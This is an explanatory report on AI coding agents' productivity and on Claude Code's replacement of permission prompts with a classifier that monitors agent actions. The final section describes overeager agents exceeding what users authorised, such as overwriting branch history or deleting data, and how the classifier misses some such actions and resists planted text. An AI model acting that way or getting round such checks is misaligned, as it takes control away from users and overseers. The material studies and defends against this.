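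METR also worried that readers might conclude the tools were useless. Its staff debated whether to write that AI had slowed the developers down or to stress only the gap between expectation and result (METR, 2025). According to the paper, the trial does not show that AI fails to speed up most programmers, and its result is compatible with large gains on new, small projects or in unfamiliar code. Becker and colleagues also expected better models to change the result. In early tests, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix in these projects on its own, although it left out documentation and tests that the projects required.

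### The follow-up and the developers who refused

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. They completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers the saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These savings correspond to speedups of about 1.22 and 1.04 times, and both intervals include no effect.

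METR does not trust these figures. By late 2025 many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex every day, and a growing number declined to do half their work without AI, even for pay. METR had also cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Among those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

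Keeping even a few such tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours alone and two with AI. The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the long task, the other nine take 18 hours either way, and the trial will show no saving.

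METR described several other problems, which it considered less severe. It gives a direction of bias only for the refusals and the withheld tasks, but for most of the others the direction follows from what went wrong:

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who expected most from AI refused to join | Too small |
| Developers withheld tasks on which AI would help most | Too small |
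| Some abandoned tasks after the draw forbade AI; one finished none of them | Too small, if the abandoned tasks were the longest |
| Some worked on other things while agents ran, so they could not say how long each task took | Too small if they counted all the waiting, too large if they left out time spent supervising |
| The finished work differed in tests, documentation or quality | Too small if the AI version was more thorough, too large if it was worse |
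| Some chose different kinds of task to suit the agents | Uncertain for time, but it makes time a poor guide to value |

The two most serious problems both make the measured gain too small, and METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers. It thinks AI was speeding them up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis by an outside author, estimates a 20% gain using deliberately generous assumptions about the missing people and tasks. The paper presents this figure as a test of how much the missing data might matter, not as a best guess. It cannot establish the true gain, because nobody knows how much time AI would have saved on the withheld tasks.

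Each fix that METR has proposed has a drawback. A shorter trial with better pay should bring back some of the developers who refused, but would cover less work. Giving everyone the same tasks, as in the 2022 Copilot trial, would lose the realism that distinguished METR's own trial. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would prevent them from withholding particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part. Later work on agents has used other designs, such as studies that measure what a whole company produces instead of timing individual tasks. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, follows a rollout of agents at Microsoft. METR's follow-up remains the main randomised evidence on how agents change the time that experienced developers need, and its tools date from late 2025.

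### Time saved and value gained

From February to April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced with AI, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. One version asked how many equally skilled copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

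A made-up example shows how the two answers can differ so much. A researcher uses an agent to build an interactive chart of her data in one hour. By hand it would have taken ten, so her speedup on that task is a factor of 10. But the chart is only a convenience, and she would have given up at most two hours of her other work to have it. She has therefore gained two hours' worth of value from one hour of work, a factor of 2.

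Over the whole week the difference is larger still. She has done 39 hours of ordinary work and a job that would have taken 10 hours without AI, so she has fitted 49 hours of work into 40, a factor of about 1.23. In value, she has produced 39 plus 2 hours' worth, or 41, a factor of about 1.03. Both figures are correct, but the first describes how long this week's work would have taken without AI, and without AI she would have chosen different work.

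Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, turn this into a general rule. They model a person who has a fixed amount of time and divides it among tasks to get the most value. AI makes some tasks quicker, so the person changes the mix. The gain can then be measured on the old mix of tasks, on the new mix, or in value, and the three come out in a fixed order:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

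The value gain is at least as large as the gain on old tasks because a person with AI could keep the old mix of tasks and do more of it, and switches only if something else is worth more. It is at most as large as the gain on new tasks because someone without AI but with enough extra hours could do the new tasks by hand, or use those hours for something better. In the example, the agent did not help with the researcher's old work, so the gain on old tasks is a factor of 1, while the value gain is 1.03 and the gain on new tasks is 1.23. Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs like the chart, on which AI saves a great deal of time but which are worth much less than the time saved.

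Answers about value have their own weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. The typical respondent also estimated, looking back, a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's trial measured a loss, although with different people. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned from the trial to correct their impressions, or they may be correcting too much. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

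Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. METR collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It measured the time each person spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. A language model then read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts without AI. The estimated time without AI was 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the person.

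METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff became. The transcripts cover only work for which people chose to use Claude Code, including tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For one person whose records METR checked in detail, those extra tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. The model's time estimates also tended to be longer than people's and were typically off by a factor of two or three, though METR had only 34 human estimates for comparison.

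Even a correct figure for the speedup in coding would not apply to the whole job. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code, working four times as fast, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours, 16 of coding and four of meetings, so the total gain on new tasks is 20/8, or 2.5. If the researcher also spent four hours a day coding before AI, the old day's work would now take five hours, one of coding and four of meetings. The gain on old tasks is therefore 8/5, or 1.6, which is also what Amdahl's law gives. By Cunningham and Whitfill's rule, the gain in value lies between 1.6 and 2.5.

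The person with the largest time saving also ran the most agents at once, averaging more than two, while the other six mostly ran one at a time. METR's trials timed tasks one by one, so they may have missed some of the benefit of supervising several agents. The value of the extra work is less clear, because people may give the additional agents tasks they would never have done themselves.

METR wants AI companies to run similar surveys, because the effect on their own researchers matters most for AI research automation. It advises them to ask about value instead of speed, and to give more weight to answers from managers or productivity researchers than to those from individual staff. Anthropic has drawn on internal surveys for its estimates for its own staff, and it faces the same difficulty in converting time saved into research progress.

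## Coding agents at Microsoft and across 718 firms

Companies' own records avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, since nobody has to give up AI for half of their work. They also cover what happens to code through review and into the product. Two large studies from 2026 use such records, one comparing engineers within Microsoft and the other comparing whole firms. In both, pull requests rose by nearly a quarter after engineers or firms adopted coding agents. In the study of firms, finished features and fixes rose much less.

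### Who took up the tools at Microsoft

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two coding agents that run in the command line (the text window where programmers type commands). For *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Emerson Murphy-Hill and two colleagues at Microsoft followed tens of thousands of engineers from 5 January, when use began to rise quickly, to 29 April. These engineers already had Copilot's code completion, chat and editor-based agent, so the study measures what the command-line agents added.

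The researchers studied adoption only for Copilot CLI, which everyone in that part of the study was free to try. Colleagues' use of the tool was the strongest predictor of first use. When more than a quarter of the people under an engineer's manager's manager had recently used it, the engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher than when none had. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 5% weekly chance would become about 14%. Engineers whose direct manager used the tool had 82% higher odds. Engineers may have copied their colleagues, or similar people may work in the same teams, and the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

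Compared with engineers who had never used Copilot in their editor, those who had used it on more than 60 days that autumn had 83% higher odds of trying the new agent, but 12–15% lower odds of still using the agent regularly over the first two weeks. The researchers suggest this is because they had a familiar tool to go back to. Engineers who had been creating two or more pull requests a week were more likely both to try the agent and to stay with it. Seniority and years at the company made little difference. Because the keenest users already produced a lot of code, a simple comparison of users with non-users would attribute to the agents a gap that existed before they were introduced.

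### The effect on merged pull requests

To deal with this, Murphy-Hill and colleagues forecast what the adopters would have done without the agents. The adopters were engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January and had merged at least two pull requests in an earlier four-week period. For comparison, the researchers sampled engineers who never used either tool, split them at random into ten groups and calculated each group's daily average. They fitted a statistical model to 461 days of earlier data to estimate how the adopters' output moved with that of the ten groups, then used the groups' output over the next 115 days to predict the adopters'. A holiday or a company-wide deadline changes the groups' output too, so the prediction takes it into account.

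The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, but the intervals overlap so much that the drop may be due to chance. Earlier research on the Cursor editor in open-source projects found a gain that vanished by the third month. The four months of Microsoft data make a brief novelty effect unlikely, but they are too short a period to show a slow decline.

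A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with one another, which removes lasting differences in skill or role. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50.1% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. The researchers call this pattern an association. Agent use may not have caused the increase, because someone with a lot of coding to do in a week will open a coding tool on more days and merge more pull requests even if the tool doesn't help.

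The same caution applies to the comparison of the two products. Engineers merged 24.9% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. Engineers may have chosen the tools for different kinds of work, or Copilot CLI may suit Microsoft's way of working because a Microsoft subsidiary makes it.

### How far to trust the 24%

The adopters chose to use the agents, and whatever led them to do so might also have raised their output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested for this by repeating the analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. They found a change of −1.1% (interval −10.6% to +8.6%), so the adopters were not already pulling ahead in the autumn. The test would miss anything that began in January. If an engineer joined a busy new project that month and installed an agent for it, the analysis would wrongly attribute the project's extra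 output to the agent. The 24% also describes people who started in the first week, and later users may gain less.

Counting merged pull requests favours small, frequent changes and treats urgent and optional work alike. The researchers also drew on 609 survey responses from people who had attended an internal event about the agents. Several described jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as splitting one huge test project into five files, so the value of their work probably rose by less than their output. The researchers did not measure the software's quality or value, and they call quality the most pressing open question. The three researchers also disclose that their employer sells AI tools and encourages their use.

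### More code, but little more finished work

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), uses data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, from 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

Chen and Stratton used a difference-in-differences design, which compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes at firms that adopted it later or never. They argue that the comparison is fair because the adoption date depended largely on how long legal checks, security approval and pilot projects took, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That is plausible, although a firm that hurries new tools through approval may also be making other changes.

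Code completion and chat assistants had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. (A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request usually contains one or more.) After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all statistically significant increases.

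Chen and Stratton measured finished work with Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks. A task, which Jira calls an issue, counts as resolved once the code for it is in use. An epic is a group of issues that make up a whole project or feature. After firms adopted agents, the numbers of resolved issues and epics rose slightly, but not significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The data are still consistent with a smaller rise, such as 8% more features delivered, which a firm would probably value.

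These figures average over everyone at a firm, including people who never opened the tools, so they understate how much an agent helps its users. But the averaging lowers the figures for both code and finished work, so it cannot explain the gap between them.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November 2026, adding data up to August. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the new version, which covers 655 firms. The table's review figures for the August version come from *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), a Pipeline Mag article that the magazine labels as AI-generated. These figures agree in direction with the paper's own summary and are close to the later figures.

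| After a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the August version's upper bound. The added months include newer agents, but the set of firms also changed, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from better tools. On current evidence, agents probably increase finished work, but by less than half as much as they increase pull requests.

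### The queue for review

Much of the extra code was waiting for someone to approve it. Woodruff reports that in the November version, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a review to begin, and the review then took 58.5% longer. In the August version, the share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes also rose, from 13% to 25%, according to Pipeline Mag. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior colleague could approve changes on their project, and that this colleague looked at the engineer's work about once a week.

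Firms responded by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. New hires would not relieve the queue quickly, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and that knowledge takes time to build. AI reviewers had taken over little of the work by March 2026. Nearly 80% of firms had used them, but they commented on only 10.8% of pull requests.

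*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review, so it benefits from that answer.

### Other explanations for the gap

Issues seem to be about as large as they were before firms adopted AI. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time did not change after adoption.

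Engineers may still do more than an issue requires. Jellyfish suggests that some of the time saved goes into extra testing, more thorough reviews and cleaning up old code. It found earlier that pull requests written with AI contain 18% more code on average. This extra work doesn't close more issues, so counting issues probably misses some of the benefit. But it would not explain why reviewers ask for changes twice as often.

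Stricter rules could explain that. The junior engineer's company had begun requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-written code after such code caused outages. Under a rule like this, review takes longer and reviewers may object to faults they used to let through, even if the code is no worse. According to Woodruff, only one of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described such a rule. Nobody has counted how many of the firms have one.

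The remaining possibility is that agents produce worse first drafts. The size of pull requests did not change significantly, so reviewers are not simply reading longer drafts. (With 30% more lines spread over 23% more pull requests, the average pull request would have grown by about 6%.) In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI can affect the quality of drafts as well as their number, and low quality can cause the bottleneck.

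Worse drafts and stricter standards would both produce more comments and more requested changes, so these data cannot separate them. Better models would reduce the delay if the drafts are the problem, but a rule that a senior engineer must approve everything would cause a queue even if every draft were perfect. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to give reviewers human and AI drafts without telling them which were which.

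### The bottleneck in numbers

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing and testing code makes up roughly 25–35% of the work of producing software. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours from request to release, with 30 hours of coding, 20 of review and 50 of everything else. Now suppose an agent makes the coding twice as fast.

| Stage | Before | Coding twice as fast | Review also takes 49% longer |
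|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30 hours | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Review | 20 hours | 20 hours | 29.8 hours |
| Everything else | 50 hours | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Total | 100 hours | 85 hours | 94.8 hours |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.18 | 1.05 |

The 49% increase in review time uses up almost two-thirds of the time the agent saved. A 75% increase would use up all of it. If review still took 49% longer, even an agent that wrote the code instantly would speed up delivery by a factor of only 1.25.

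The result depends heavily on how much of the work is coding. DX (2026), a company that studies developers' productivity, cites Microsoft research that found engineers spend only about 14% of their time writing code. If coding took 14 of the 100 hours and review still took 20, doubling the speed of coding would save 7 hours but the longer review would add 9.8, so the feature would arrive 2.8 hours later than before.

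Waiting for review harms a firm's total output less than it harms the delivery date of a single feature, like the one in the example, because authors can work on something else in the meantime. But reviewers have more changes to review. If 23% more pull requests each took 49% more of their working time, their total review time would be 1.23 × 1.49 = 1.83 times what it was. The true increase is smaller, because part of the 49% is surely waiting.

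### Code written and software released

Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), an article from MIT's business school, describes a similar gap but reports on a separate study. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. Because many developers who appear not to use AI use it privately, the study matches each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when private use was rarer.

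They estimated the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. With all three, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. They also worked on 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases, the versions published for people to use. These gains are far larger than those in the Jellyfish data, partly because they describe individual adopters rather than the average employee of a firm that bought a licence.

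Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by treating software production as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. How far one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort. In a simple version of such a model that gives the two equal weight, output is

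Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code that arrives from the previous stage and H is human effort, both equal to 1 at the start. The exponent −3 follows from an elasticity of 0.25. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. If X grows without limit, Y rises by only 26%, so almost all of the possible gain comes from the first doubling. After that, only more human effort, or tools that reduce the need for it, will help much.

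New apps appeared faster in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, and somewhat faster in Google's Play Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The additional apps may be of poor quality, or people may not have found them yet.

Quartz (2026) points out that the study leaves out companies' internal software and that code written today may be released months later, so some of the gap could close with time. The Jellyfish data cover work inside companies, and the gains also shrink there between writing code and delivering it. Because the study and the Jellyfish data agree, it is less likely that Jira or any one firm's rules produced the result.

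### Jobs at the firms

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment that they could attribute to AI. For firms that adopted agents, the August version rules out falls of more than 2.9% in total staff (counted from LinkedIn profiles) and more than 13.8% in engineers (counted from activity in Jellyfish).

The first figure is more precise but less informative, because total staff includes people in sales, support and other work. If engineers make up a fifth of a firm, losing 10% of them would reduce total staff by only 2%, which the data don't rule out. The figure for engineers is more direct, but it is also consistent with sizeable cuts. The data for both figures end in March 2026. Up to then, the clearest change was that engineers spent less time on coding and more on review.

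### Why the individual and firm results fit together

The Microsoft and Jellyfish studies agree on nearly the same measure, with 24% more merged pull requests in one and 23% more pull requests in the other. They seem to conflict only if readers mistake a pull request for a finished feature. An engineer can complete a quarter more changes while the firm delivers few extra features, because a feature needs several changes, a decision to build it and someone free to review it.

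Comparing colleagues can also make a gain look larger than it is for the company. For example, a team of ten engineers might merge 10 pull requests each per month, the most its reviewers can approve. If five of them adopt agents and start merging 12 each, the other five can merge only 8 each. The adopters then appear 50% more productive than their colleagues, but the team still merges 100. The Microsoft forecast was based on non-adopters, so if the adopters' changes delayed theirs, the true gain is below 24%. Chen and Stratton's comparison is less exposed to this problem because different firms do not share reviewers.

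Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years with their model. If review stays as slow as it is, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Five years is a long time to extrapolate from data that mostly predate the current agents, so the gap between the two scenarios deserves more attention than either number.

That gap gives companies a strong reason to speed up review, and Woodruff worries about how they will do it. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, which Woodruff takes as a sign that reviewers are catching the additional faults. This evidence is incomplete, because bug reports are a poor guide to serious outages and firms that pay to track their engineering may be more careful than most. But if Woodruff is right, part of the delay comes from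 reviewers catching faults. A company can shorten the delay with smaller changes and better tests, or by approving code that nobody has read, and its time to approval alone will not show which it did.

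## Claude Code's move from human approval to automated checks

When people approve code without reading it, they remove a check at the end of the work. Many people had already dropped an earlier check, the permission prompt. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file edit and command, a setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative". Since then, a second AI model has made most of those decisions in new sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic argues that people had largely stopped reading the prompts, so their approval protected them less than it seemed to.

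### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who answer dozens or hundreds of similar requests a day start approving them by reflex.

The two figures are weak evidence on their own. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a harmless plan because they would prefer another approach. Plans are also easier to judge than commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, notes that plans and previews of edits give the reader the most information, while the usual prompt shows a raw command on a single line. *Don't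 Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine even though the script could do anything. Problems with human approval contributed to the damage in 105 of the reports. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

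Many people set up Claude Code to ask for permission less often. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules are narrow, but 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers much the same thing.

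*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 61% among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so reviewing code carefully is a poor predictor of reading permission prompts closely. The share was higher among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among the rest (43%). Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative.

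Fatigue also makes past approvals a poor record of what people want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn tool makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited budget, so more prompts can make oversight worse. It imagines two automatic guards that refer risky actions to a person. The person reads all five actions that the first guard refers, but the second refers hundreds, and by the three-hundredth the person approves a malicious one without reading it.

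### From approving to interrupting

People who stop approving each action may still supervise in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that as users gain experience, they roughly double their use of full automatic approval but also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. The company concludes that legally requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

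The rise in interruptions is small, and The Decoder noted that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. Some of the rise may come from harder tasks, which need more human input. Most interruptions seem intended to steer the work. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Similarly, 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

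Interrupting Claude Code works well when a mistake develops slowly, such as a repair in the wrong part of the code, but not when a single command deletes data in a second. It also requires someone to be watching. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

### Claude Code's permission modes

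Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a trial on its Team plan. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, except for people who had already chosen another setting. In newer versions it is the starting mode on every plan in the terminal and in the editor VS Code, with a few exceptions, according to Anthropic's documentation. Users can switch between modes at any time:

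| Mode | What runs without asking a person | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and other read-only actions | The person answers a prompt |
| Accept edits | Also edits and common file commands inside the project | The person answers a prompt |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | No edits to source files until the person approves a plan |
| Auto | Whatever the rules or the second model allow | The second model blocks it, or in a few cases the person decides |
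| Don't ask | Read-only actions and those a rule allows | Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few prompts remain, such as for deleting the home folder |

A quarter of sessions started in bypass permissions mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments where the agent can't damage the computer it runs on. Anthropic built auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise have used bypass.

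### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers, which sort actions by how much damage they could do.

Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately, as do actions that the user's rules allow. Auto mode suspends the broadest of those rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands run unchecked.

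Edits to files inside the project also go ahead without a check, because people can inspect and undo them through version control and checking every edit would slow down routine work.

All other actions go to the classifier, a separate model that decides whether they may run. In the online shop from the first section, the agent could read and rewrite the date code freely. A command to run the tests would go to the classifier unless the user had a narrow rule allowing it. If the agent tried to delete the table of discount codes from the live database, the classifier should block it, because the programmer had asked the agent only to fix the expiry dates.

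The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt, and most actions pass. If the first stage flags an action, the second reviews the same information and reasons step by step, which clears most of the false alarms.

The classifier bases its decision on the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because an agent could make a persuasive but wrong argument, for example that the user had implicitly approved the action. It also does not receive command results or file contents, because someone could have planted misleading text in them. When Anthropic tested a version that included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised.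 When Anthropic supplied only the actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it lacks some context for judging the agent's actions. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or guessed it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against planted text.

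The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not permit the agent to delete a whole batch of them. By default, the classifier also blocks actions such as deploying to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk and merging a pull request that no person has approved, unless the user has clearly asked for them.

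In March, the default list of blocked actions included sending changes directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that everyone builds on. Anthropic's current documentation lists this as allowed in the project the user is working on, unless the project has its own rule against it. If there is no such rule, an agent can add code to the shared codebase without a pull request or a reviewer.

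### When control returns to the person

After a block, the agent receives the reason and is instructed to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the decision. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to showing permission prompts, and auto mode resumes once the person approves an action. This limits how long a misguided agent can keep attempting something it should not do. In scripted runs, where nobody is available to approve actions, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of the task.

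A user can also set limits in ordinary language. If someone types "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes even where the default rules would allow them. But it looks for that instruction in the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, like the instruction about gift cards in the first section. A written rule that denies the action is therefore safer. Permission has to be more specific than prohibition. To let the agent overwrite a branch's history, for instance, the user has to name the branch.

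Auto mode makes clarifying questions rarer because it encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask. In its February study, Anthropic described these questions as an important form of oversight and found that Claude Code asked them more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

### The results from March

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data to the wrong place. The real cases were actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

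| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the false alarm rate from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. In a session with 500 ordinary actions, the lower rate means two needless blocks instead of more than 40. Users would probably not have tolerated the higher rate for long, and many already habitually switched the checks off.

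The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. Anthropic calls auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks and "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

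### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The careful group may be small. In a study for Anthropic, a research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a custom environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. That command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

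The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of times they disagreed in each direction, and subtraction gives the other two cells:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

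Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, but 76 points more than a person alone.

A second check adds much more when it fails on different cases from the first, but people caught fewer of the commands the classifier missed than their overall success rate would suggest. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of those 116 commands, or about 16, but they caught six. The commands the classifier missed were probably harder to recognise, and the testers mostly stopped the more obvious ones.

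The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a number that a long coding session easily reaches. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation for the drop, though the testers who got that far may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

### How far the experiment applies to real work

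Anthropic sells the product, paid for the study and chose what to publish, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for chance or small choices in the analysis to explain. The experiment counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result therefore needs to be read alongside the false-alarm rate from March.

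The setting matters more, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer with access to a company's customer database has more reason to read the prompt and knows what the command should do. Careful reviewers could do much better than the 13.6% average, which doesn't show how well the best testers did.

People caught more in a different experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of these seven. They had only 18 prompts to read, each describing the action in plain language, including any money or recipient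 involved. The seven actions, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, were also much milder than those in Anthropic's study, and some participants may have wanted them.

Yan also tested a version in which a model screened the actions and referred doubtful ones to the person. The model referred all seven, and people then approved 46% of them. Referring an action to a person therefore protects less than refusing it. Auto mode refuses first and asks the person only after repeated blocks.

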